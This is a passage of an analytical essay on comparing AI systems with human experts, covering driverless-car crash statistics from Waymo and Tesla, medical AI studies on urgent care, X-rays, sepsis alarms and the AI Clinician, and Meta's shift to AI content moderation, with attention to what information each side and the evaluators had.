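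Injury rates are also hard to compare because a human-driven car always has someone in it, while a driverless one may be empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Crashes of empty cars caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Putting fewer people at risk per mile is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. The benefit shrinks if empty taxis add traffic.

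Remote staff also contribute to Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a car that needs it, but NHTSA's database lists the operator as "none" for every driverless Waymo crash in their sample. It lists driverless Cruise cars as having a remote operator, without separating people who steered the car from people who only advised it. The study could not measure how many crashes remote staff prevented. Waymo's crash rate is the rate of a service that includes those people, so it is the right figure for a city deciding whether to admit the service but would mislead a company planning to run the same software without them.

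### The supervised driver

A person sits in the driver's seat on every FSD trip, so human knowledge always affects FSD's safety record. Tesla's executives have still cited statistics that they say prove FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, according to *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

Tesla counts a collision as major when an airbag or a similar one-use safety device deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at impact or at any time in the five seconds before. Tesla's reason, quoted in Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), is that the window "accounts for the time required for drivers to recognize potential hazards" and take control. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, replies that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger.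 NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window.

An invented example shows how the driver and the five-second window can each affect the crash figures. Suppose people drive 10 million miles with a system like FSD and 10 million without it. The system gets into 100 situations that would end in a major collision if nobody intervened. Drivers take over in time in 90 of them. In four of the other ten, the system is on at impact or went off less than five seconds before. In the remaining six, the driver takes over between five and 30 seconds before impact but can't prevent the collision. People driving without the system have eight major collisions.

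| How the evaluator counts | Collisions with the system | Collisions without it | The system appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second window, with later collisions counted as manual driving | 4 | 14 | 71% safer |
| 30-second window | 10 | 8 | 25% more dangerous |
| No human supervisor | 100 | 8 | 12.5 times as dangerous |

The longer window corrects the first error, but a window of any length misses the 90 collisions that drivers prevented. Those drivers may have heard a siren, recognised a junction where the car had gone wrong before, or seen a child about to run. In such cases, the system's record looks better because of what the drivers knew.

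In its *Article 39* dashboard, the evidence it gives regulators for approval in Europe, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates. It says that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would mischaracterise the design. That is a fair defence of FSD as a driver's aid, but it weakens any claim that the software alone is safer than a person.

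Drivers' judgement also helps the system's record when they leave it off. Someone who knows that a junction is confusing, or sees fog ahead, may drive that stretch herself. Those difficult miles then count as human driving, much as the hospital's AI in the previous section passed ill-looking patients to the doctor. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which has the same effect. Tesla acknowledges on its dashboard that the figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation, and that these could influence when drivers switch the system on.

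Tesla's comparison does separate types of road, which matters because 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. On small local roads the shares were 4% and 11%. Within every type of road, Tesla reports fewer major collisions with FSD than in those manually driven cars, with reductions ranging from 40% on local roads to 50% on urban collector roads and 69% on arterial roads. Tesla presents these as associations in observed driving, and says it can't exclude other differences within each road type.

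### Which human-driven cars Tesla uses

The claims of sevenfold or tenfold safety come from a different comparison, with an American average that Tesla estimates from government data. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) summarises several objections from a May 2026 Reuters investigation. One is that Tesla compares crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with government data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. The towing data include many milder crashes, which inflates the human rate. The letter adds that Tesla could have used a separate government category for airbag deployments. Tesla argues that the towing data are the closest available match to its definition, since other databases contain mostly minor crashes or only fatal ones.

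The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that newer cars have. Koopman shows how much this matters with figures from Tesla's November 2025 report. Teslas using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times the American average of 1.5 million. But that was only 1.8 times the 5 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Most of the apparent advantage over the average driver is therefore present even with FSD off.

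Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one, and it is right on several points. The cars are similar, and the same sensors and software detect collisions in both groups. This also weakens another of Koopman's objections, that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would report it. Missing crashes make Tesla look safer when it is compared with government data, but they matter between two groups of Teslas only if they are more common in one group. The comparison still doesn't account for drivers choosing which trips to use FSD on or for the help they give it, and people who pay for FSD may be different kinds of drivers from people who don't. Koopman concludes that a fair test might find FSD safer or more dangerous, and that Tesla's report can't show which.

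Tesla's 2026 figures from Europe use this better baseline. EVwire reports that between 10 April and 26 July, cars using FSD in five countries covered 41.9 million highway kilometres without a collision. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. At that rate, the FSD group would be expected to have eight or nine collisions, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 5,000. Tesla also reported six FSD collisions on other roads. zecar explains that both counts began only when each country approved the system, so the two groups drove in the same markets over the same period. It still advises caution until a third party or a regulator verifies the data. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September Tesla was claiming 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres on all roads.

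Chance does not explain the highway result, but drivers using FSD on easier journeys might, and so might having both the driver and the system watch the road. If the second explanation is right, FSD would be a useful aid, but the result would still be weak evidence about how safe FSD is without the driver.

Before approval, Tesla's test drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That wording doesn't rule out collisions that Tesla blamed on something else. If ordinary Tesla drivers go several million miles between major collisions, even having none in 793,000 miles would be weak evidence of safety.

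Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had also given these self-published statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. Ten of the eleven independent researchers Reuters consulted called the material misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026). Senators have written to NHTSA to ask whether it has ever checked Tesla's claims, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the letter.

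Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's own taxis in Austin, which operate without an ordinary driver in control, crashed four times as often as people do. The crashes it describes include two in which a car reversed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph. Teoh and colleagues judged only 7% of the backing crashes in their sample serious enough for a person to report. If the human figure leaves out such minor crashes, the comparison is unfair to Tesla for the same reason that a raw count of 372 crashes would be unfair to Waymo.

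### Replayed drives

Crash data accumulate slowly, but a developer needs to assess a new version of its software before releasing it. One method is to replay the log of a real drive in simulation, with the software in place of the human driver. The log typically records where each vehicle and pedestrian was at each moment. It may not record the signals they exchanged, so the human driver may again have had private information that the software lacks.

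Suppose a driver approaching a crossing sees a pedestrian wave her through. She drives on, and he crosses behind her. The log shows a pedestrian at the kerb and a car that failed to stop, but not the wave. In the replay, the software stops and scores better than she did, although she made no mistake. An evaluator who grades her from the log has less information than she had, like the hospital panel that saw only the records.

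The missing cue can also count against the software. Suppose in another recorded drive, the driver nods to a pedestrian, who then steps out. In the replay, the software approaches a little faster and doesn't nod, but the simulated pedestrian steps out anyway because he follows his recorded path. The simulation registers a collision with someone who would have waited on a real street. Developers can program simulated people to react to the car, but then the result depends on how well the program predicts how real people would react.

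Sound and local knowledge cause a similar problem. A driver may slow down because she hears a siren behind a building, or because she knows a school is about to let its pupils out. If nothing happens, a log of positions shows only an unexplained delay. An evaluator scoring smoothness or journey time would lower her score, and one counting avoided collisions would give her no credit.

### What a model driver knows

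Some developers replace the recorded human with a model driver, which can face the same simulated danger as the software. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk and always watching the danger. This is a higher standard than crash statistics provide, since those include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for NIEON because nobody knows how many miles real people drive while sober and attentive.

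A real driver has to choose what to watch. If a cyclist is on the right and a van is edging out on the left, even an alert driver can watch the wrong one. The NIEON model assumes a driver who is already watching whichever one becomes the hazard, which is a kind of hindsight. But it may still lack other information an alert person would use, such as a wave or knowledge of the street.

The United Nations takes a similar approach in Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. Its guidance includes a model of a "competent and careful" human driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver begins to perceive a risk when the other car's centre is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres in that time.

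The model driver reacts only to the other car's movement. A person might also notice an indicator, a driver glancing over her shoulder, or a lane that is about to end. Someone who recognised the danger one second earlier would start braking about 17 metres sooner at that speed. Software that beats the model has beaten a driver with ordinary reflexes and no anticipation. It may still be worse than a careful driver who anticipates hazards, and much better than the many people looking at their phones.

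### How much the missing cues matter

Waymo reports that its driverless cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where the human benchmark predicts 93, and in nine that injured a cyclist, where it predicts 65. This suggests that eye contact and gestures, which driverless cars lack, aren't essential to avoiding injuries. Human drivers may benefit from these cues, but they appear to lose more through inattention and other failings. The independent evidence is more limited. Teoh and colleagues counted one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and their cyclist data are consistent with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers have to almost four times as many.

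Crash counts miss some failures to read a situation. According to the senators' letter, former Tesla workers who labelled video from its cars told Reuters of vehicles that would not pull over for emergency services. The letter also cites a news report of five Waymos blocking first responders during a shooting, and accounts of Teslas passing a school bus with its stop arm out. A person would usually understand these scenes from sirens, lights and gestures, but the letter gives no rates for human drivers or the driving systems, so we can't tell from it how much better people are. The senators want NHTSA to make companies report such incidents along with the miles driven. A fair comparison would also need to include how often human drivers do the same things, which police crash records don't show.

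## Medicine: what doctors saw that the record left out

Medicine has few simple counts like crashes per mile, so evaluators often rely on other doctors' opinions, old hospital records or written test cases. Each can leave out something the treating doctor knew.

### An online urgent care clinic

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American online clinic, patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. Software from the company K Health reads the answers and the patient's medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do.

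Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the AI's advice with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits. Physician graders rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctors in 11.3%, and the rest were ties. The graders judged 2.8% of the AI's plans and 4.6% of the doctors' plans potentially harmful.

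The AI, the doctors and the graders all had different information:

| | AI | Treating doctor | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat answers and medical record** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **What the patient said on video** | No | Yes | Yes, from a transcript |
| **How the patient looked** | No | Yes | No |
| **The AI's advice** | – | Yes, after scrolling down | Yes |

The graders' reasons show where the video visit helped. They explained their scores for 111 visits in which either the AI or the doctor did better and at least one of their plans was inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctors did better in 40 of these. The most common reason, in 8.0% of the 111, was that the AI would have sent someone to an emergency department needlessly, such as a young, healthy patient with Covid-19. In 6.2%, the patient's story was inconsistent or changed between the chat and the call. For example, some patients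 mentioned a recent infection only on video, and others contradicted what they had typed about breathlessness. In 4.4%, the AI got the diagnosis wrong when the doctor could see the problem on screen, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye or thrush in the mouth. The AI also failed to recommend necessary in-person care (5.9%) or tests (3.3%), and overlooked risk factors (3.1%).

Patients' changed stories and visible signs account for about 12 of the doctors' 40 wins. Information only the doctors had may also explain some of the emergency trips they avoided, since a doctor can see whether a patient is struggling to breathe.

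The AI did better in the other 71 visits, mostly for reasons that had little to do with seeing the patient. Doctors skipped tests or treated without them (22.8%), departed from guidelines (16.3%) or failed to refer patients for in-person care (15.2%). A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a virus, for example, is probably not responding to how the patient looks. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's lead. Without those visits, the AI would have scored higher in 16% of cases and the doctors in 12%.

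Several features of the study pushed the result one way or the other:

- **The AI advised first.** The graders could mark its advice down because of something the patient said later. This is unfair to the AI if the aim is to learn who reasons better from the same facts. It is fair if the clinic wants to know what would happen if patients took the AI's advice and skipped the doctor.
- **The graders read transcripts.** If a doctor ordered a test because the patient looked exhausted, but didn't say so aloud, the test could look needless. This favours the AI.
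- **The graders knew which plan was the AI's.** K Health paid for the study and its employees conducted the grading, so any bias probably favours the AI, although some doctors might judge software more harshly.
- **"Optimal" largely meant following guidelines.** K Health had built guideline-based rules into the software. The graders did consider context, such as a patient's travel plans, but the study did not follow patients to see who recovered. This favours the AI wherever a good reason for departing from a guideline went unspoken.
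- **The doctors could read the AI's advice.** Nobody knows how often they did. If it improved their decisions, the study understates the AI's lead over doctors working alone.

The researchers also chose symptoms for which the software had already proved accurate, and left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which it withheld its advice. In these visits, the software had estimated a middling chance that the patient needed emergency care and suggested only that the doctor consider a referral. The graders scored the doctors and the AI on the same 461 visits, so the exclusion did not give the doctors harder cases. But it removed visits in which seeing the patient may have mattered most, so the result is too favourable to the AI if applied to the whole clinic.

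The AI scored higher in about 96 visits and the doctors in about 52, a lead of 44. To cancel that lead, the doctors would have had to score higher in 44 more of the 133 withheld visits than the AI did, a margin equal to a third of those visits. That would sharply reverse the pattern in the other visits, but the software withheld its advice because it was unsure, so the pattern may not hold. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors miss routine tests and referrals that software could remind them about, but much weaker evidence for removing the doctors.

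### X-ray models and the patient's history

K Health's software had to give its advice before the doctor acted. Many other models receive material that already reflects what clinicians know. A chest X-ray, for example, is taken because someone ordered it, and it may show a drain that a doctor put in after making the diagnosis.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, tested how well a patient's history could predict X-ray findings without the X-ray. They trained a text model on discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays, with no notes from the current one, and a standard image model on the X-rays. The table gives each model's AUC for some of the 13 findings they studied. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

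| Finding | Earlier notes, no X-ray | X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| **Lung lesion** | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| **Fracture** | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| **Fluid in the lungs** | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| **Collapsed lung (pneumothorax)** | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| **Pneumonia** | 0.59 | 0.71 |

For lung lesions and fractures, old notes predicted the finding about as well as the X-ray did. Earlier research found that image models can identify a patient's demographic traits or the scanner type, so an X-ray model might be estimating who is likely to be ill instead of detecting the illness.

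Wang and colleagues paired each X-ray that showed a finding with one that did not, choosing patients whose earlier notes gave them nearly the same risk. A model that only inferred the patient's history would do no better than chance on these pairs. The image model's AUC fell by a statistically significant amount for all 13 findings.

This doesn't prove that the model was relying on the history. Matched patients are harder to tell apart, because someone with a long record of heart disease may have an abnormal-looking chest even when they aren't acutely ill. A model that used only signs of disease could therefore also do worse on them. The reference standard has a related weakness. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the radiologists may have known the patient's history.

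The finding still matters for a comparison with radiologists. Suppose a model and a radiologist score equally well when both see only the image. If the model gets part of its score by inferring the patient's history, that part adds little in a hospital, where the radiologist can read the history herself. Reading it may also raise her score, though only an experiment that varies the information radiologists receive can show by how much.

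The image model also performed worst on patients whom doctors would already suspect of having disease. For fluid in the lungs, its AUC was 0.91 among the quarter of patients with the lowest risk based on their notes, and 0.81 among the quarter with the highest. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models may be most useful for catching unexpected problems in low-risk patients.

### Sepsis alarms that follow the doctor

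An alarm is useful only if it tells clinicians something they don't already know. When Kamran and colleagues tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, they studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and their full results show how much the choice of predictions matters:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
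| **All, up to discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Before the patient met the sepsis criteria** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Also before the first sign of treatment** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases in the middle row, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant test before the patient met the criteria. Many of the "early" predictions therefore came after clinicians already suspected sepsis.

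The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion explains only part of the fall in its AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Sepsis is harder to predict early, whatever the inputs, but the larger fall for Epic's model suggests that the model also depended on what clinicians were doing. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

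Epic's second version performed much better in Wong and colleagues' study. Its correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order, depending on the health system. False alarms remain a problem, since only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second.

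The second version's inputs still include procedures and medications, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so its predictions may reflect some of what clinicians suspect.

The sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators count. The usual method takes each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this with checking whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. Across 31,951 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second, which counted only 4% of alarms as correct. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, but Wong and colleagues' sites had. There, a similar count over 12 hours gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

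None of these figures measures how soon doctors would recognise sepsis by themselves. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* offers some evidence on this from a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the formal definition. An alarm that sounds five hours before that point could therefore still come two hours after a doctor would have started treatment.

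### The "AI Clinician"

A claim that an AI chooses treatments better than doctors do is harder to check than an alarm. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the value of the AI's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices. The paper also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the AI's recommendations.

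The system learned from intensive-care records by reinforcement learning, a method in which software looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients' conditions into 750 types, and allowed five levels of each of the two treatments, which gave 25 combinations. The system earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

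To estimate how patients would have fared under the AI, the researchers used importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the AI's recommendations. For a patient whose stay lasted *T* blocks, the weight is:

**weight = product over blocks 1 to *T* of (chance that the AI would choose the dose given ÷ chance that doctors would choose it)**

If the AI always recommends a single dose, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 when the doctor gave any other. One mismatch during a stay therefore reduces the patient's weight to zero. If doctors give the recommended dose 70% of the time and a stay lasts 13 blocks, only about 1% of patients (0.7^13) would receive the recommended dose in every block, and the whole estimate would depend on them.

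Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in a similar sepsis system several months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 counted towards the estimate. Those patients were hardly typical, since they stayed for about 15 hours, compared with 52 for the average patient.

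The weighting can also make a dangerous policy look good. To evaluate a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, the method keeps only patients who received neither. Doctors had left these patients untreated because the patients were less ill, so most survived. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the model's 500 versions, giving neither treatment scored higher than the doctors' policy.

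A system trained on such data can learn to withhold treatment from the people who need it most. Gottesman and colleagues' software recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The software had almost no examples of what happened without treatment, so it wrongly inferred that doing little might be better.

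Some of what the doctors knew was in the hospital's computers but was lost when researchers summarised the data in four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, then recover within minutes of a dose of vasopressors. The summary for that block may show normal pressure and a dose of the drug, as if the doctor had treated someone who didn't need it. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI could learn from such blocks to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

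They also rebuilt the system and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence about the original system, because they lacked its code, used one-hour blocks and studied only patients who had received both treatments. Their objection to the evaluation method does not depend on the rebuilt system.

The finding that fewer patients died when doctors matched the AI's doses is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, and found the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. But they got a similar curve when the recommendations were random, and when the policy was never to treat. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends small doses will mostly match the doctors on less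 sick patients, who were more likely to survive.

Researchers can check such estimates in a simulation, where they can run the same patient again under a different treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag did this for sepsis. A learned policy looked good in estimates from the simulated records but performed poorly when they ran it on the simulated patients.

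The follow-up paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave more details of the method and described the system more modestly, as a demonstration that reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had similarly suggested using old records to identify the best decisions doctors already make, and avoiding policies doctors have rarely tried.

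*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how critical care physicians respond to such advice. The physicians chose treatments for sepsis cases from a grid of options that experts had rated. The researchers compared how often the physicians chose the best option with how often they would have done so by always following the AI. They also recorded whether physicians chose the plan the AI mentioned, a neighbouring one or something else. Finally, they estimated the value of the AI's recommendations from past patients' records, which carries the same risk of error as it did for the AI Clinician.

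### Language models and written cases

Language models can discuss almost any case that someone can write down, so researchers often give a model and a group of doctors the same written case. Some of these studies also take away the doctors' usual tools, which probably lowers the doctors' scores. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, for example, did not let doctors use search engines.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with access to their references. Some could also use GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. A lack of references can't explain that gap. The task was still easier than practice in one respect,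 because whoever wrote the cases had already examined the patient and decided which findings to include.

In a harder test, published in *Science* in 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the real records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing where they came from. With only the information available when patients arrived, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. With the records available at admission to hospital, the model scored 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%.

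This is a matched-information baseline, and the result is strong for a model that newer ones have since overtaken. But the two physicians never met the patients. The doctors who did could see how distressed the patients were and ask them more questions, and the study did not measure how much that would have improved the two physicians' diagnoses. The model also relied on notes by staff who had seen the patients. By the time of admission, those notes included the emergency doctors' findings and suspicions, so the 82% does not show how well the model would do without them.

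A comparison in working clinics can avoid this problem by letting clinicians see the patient in both groups. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) took this approach in a study of 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reviewers worked from the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. The study also found no statistically significant difference in how patients later said they felt. The result supports giving clinicians such a tool, but the study did not test the AI treating patients alone.

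## Content moderation: what reviewers and AI systems are shown

No laboratory test can settle whether a post breaks a platform's rules on harassment or hate speech, as a biopsy can for some disputed diagnoses. Evaluators have to use another person's reading of the post and the rules as the reference standard. That reading can depend on how much of the situation the person saw.

### Meta's claims

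Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 19 March 2026 that it would gradually give more moderation work to advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests the new systems caught "two times more" adult sexual solicitation than its review teams while reducing the error rate by more than 60%. "Two times more" probably means twice as much, but it could mean three times as much.

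In June the Financial Times reported a broader claim by Meta that its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. The models had already taken over about half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) both summarise the report.

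Some employees objected. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. The newspaper also reported internal complaints that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, but Meta rejects those complaints.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the testing in general terms. The company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", and deploys the system only once it consistently does better than "our current methods of content enforcement". Those methods include older software and, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes, moderators from contractors such as Accenture. If the experienced reviewers supply the correct answers, no system can score higher than they do, so the AI must have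 outperformed someone else. Someone else must have decided which answers were correct if the experienced reviewers are the people the AI outperformed.

Meta's announcements don't settle this, and they also omit the number of posts in the tests, the share that broke the rules and what the reviewers could see. It is unclear which model the 13% figure is for, because Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

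The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plans. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, hoped for fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in less widely supported languages. They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study in October, for which the Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board asked the public, among other questions, how such moderation compares with human review and how to audit it.

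### What the percentages leave open

An AI can catch twice as many violations as human reviewers simply by looking at more posts. Suppose 1,000 posts solicit sex and users report 300 of them. Reviewers see only the reported posts and remove 270. An AI that scans every post removes 600, although it misses 40% of the violations it reads and the reviewers miss only 10%. The platform gains from having the AI scan everything. But if the AI also replaced the reviewers, and did no better on reported posts than on others, it would remove 180 of the 300 reported posts instead of 270.

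Meta hasn't said whether people and AI judged the same posts. It also claims that one system stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that "no existing review team had caught", but the reviewers may never have seen those attempts.

The word "errors" is just as uncertain. It could mean wrongful removals only, or wrongful removals plus missed violations. In this invented test, 1,000 posts break the rules and "errors" covers both:

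| | Reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations found** | 700 | 770 |
| **Violations missed** | 300 | 230 |
| **Innocent posts removed** | 100 | 118 |
| **All errors** | 400 | 348 |

The AI finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, as Meta claims, but it also removes 18% more innocent posts. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as errors, the AI would remove 87 innocent posts instead of 118. Neither count accounts for severity, so a system could make fewer errors than people and still do more harm if it missed more threats but fewer nude paintings.

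Meta regularly publishes one measure of accuracy, enforcement precision, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines as the percentage of removals that were correct. Precision was then above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. The rise on Instagram is encouraging, but the figures don't separate AI decisions from human ones. Precision also doesn't count violations that stay up, so a system that removed only the most blatant posts could score very well.

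### How the reference reader changes the score

Meta's statistics show how much the people who set the correct answers can affect a result. The company estimates how common violations are by labelling samples of content. Between two quarters of 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how the samples were labelled. A shift of that size in a test's reference labels could easily create or hide a 13% difference between people and AI.

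Meta also said it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In those reports, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the samples, the labeling model may also miss violations that the removal model missed, and they would go uncounted.

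Whether the AI or the human reviewer is judged to have made a mistake can depend on the reference standard. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video in which a juice-box emoji stands for Jews, because the words sound alike. The same emoji could appear in the comment "Too many 🧃 at our school", in a thread where parents are complaining about sugary drinks at lunch. An AI that knows the code but sees only the comment would remove it, while a human reviewer who has never heard of the code would leave it up. The removal is a mistake if the reference standard takes the thread into account, but it could be judged correct if the standard is based on the comment alone.

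| What the reference reader knows | Correct verdict | AI | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment alone | Leave up | Wrong | Right |
| The comment and the code | Remove | Right | Wrong |
| The comment, the code and the thread | Leave up | Wrong | Right |

The reviewer gets the right answer in the last row by luck. If the same words had appeared under a post about a Jewish family joining the school, a reader who could see the thread would have removed them. Neither an AI nor a reference reader can tell the two cases apart if they see only the comment.

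Training can also bring an AI's judgments closer to its graders'. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) explains that policy makers first label a few hundred examples to define the correct answers. Policy teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. The researchers trained language models on small sets of examples sampled in the same way as the reference labels. The paper describes these models as capable of "surpassing average human performance", but its results compare training methods and include no scores for people.

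Learning the official interpretation of a policy is an advantage if that interpretation is sound, but a flaw in the test if the graders share a misunderstanding. Suppose they all mistake a friendly phrase in a regional dialect for an insult. A model trained on their labels will copy the mistake and be scored as correct, while a reviewer who speaks the dialect and recognizes the phrase as friendly will be marked wrong.

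### What each side may have

The table lists information that can change a verdict. Who has it depends on the platform's software and on how much time reviewers get.

| Information | How it can change the verdict | Who is more likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier conversation** | An apparent threat is a line from a film the users are discussing | A reviewer who can open the thread |
| **Account history** | A polite message is the tenth that its sender has sent to someone who asked him to stop | Either |
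| **User reports** | The person who received a "joke" explains why it frightened her | A reviewer handling the report |
| **Dialect** | An insult in one region is a greeting in another | A reviewer from the region |
| **Local events** | A street name has become a call to join a riot | A reviewer who follows local news |
| **Sign-in records** | A new location and password suggest that someone has stolen the account | AI |
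| **Similar posts elsewhere** | A plausible advertisement is one of thousands of copies | AI |
| **The full policy** | A rarely used exception protects the post | AI |

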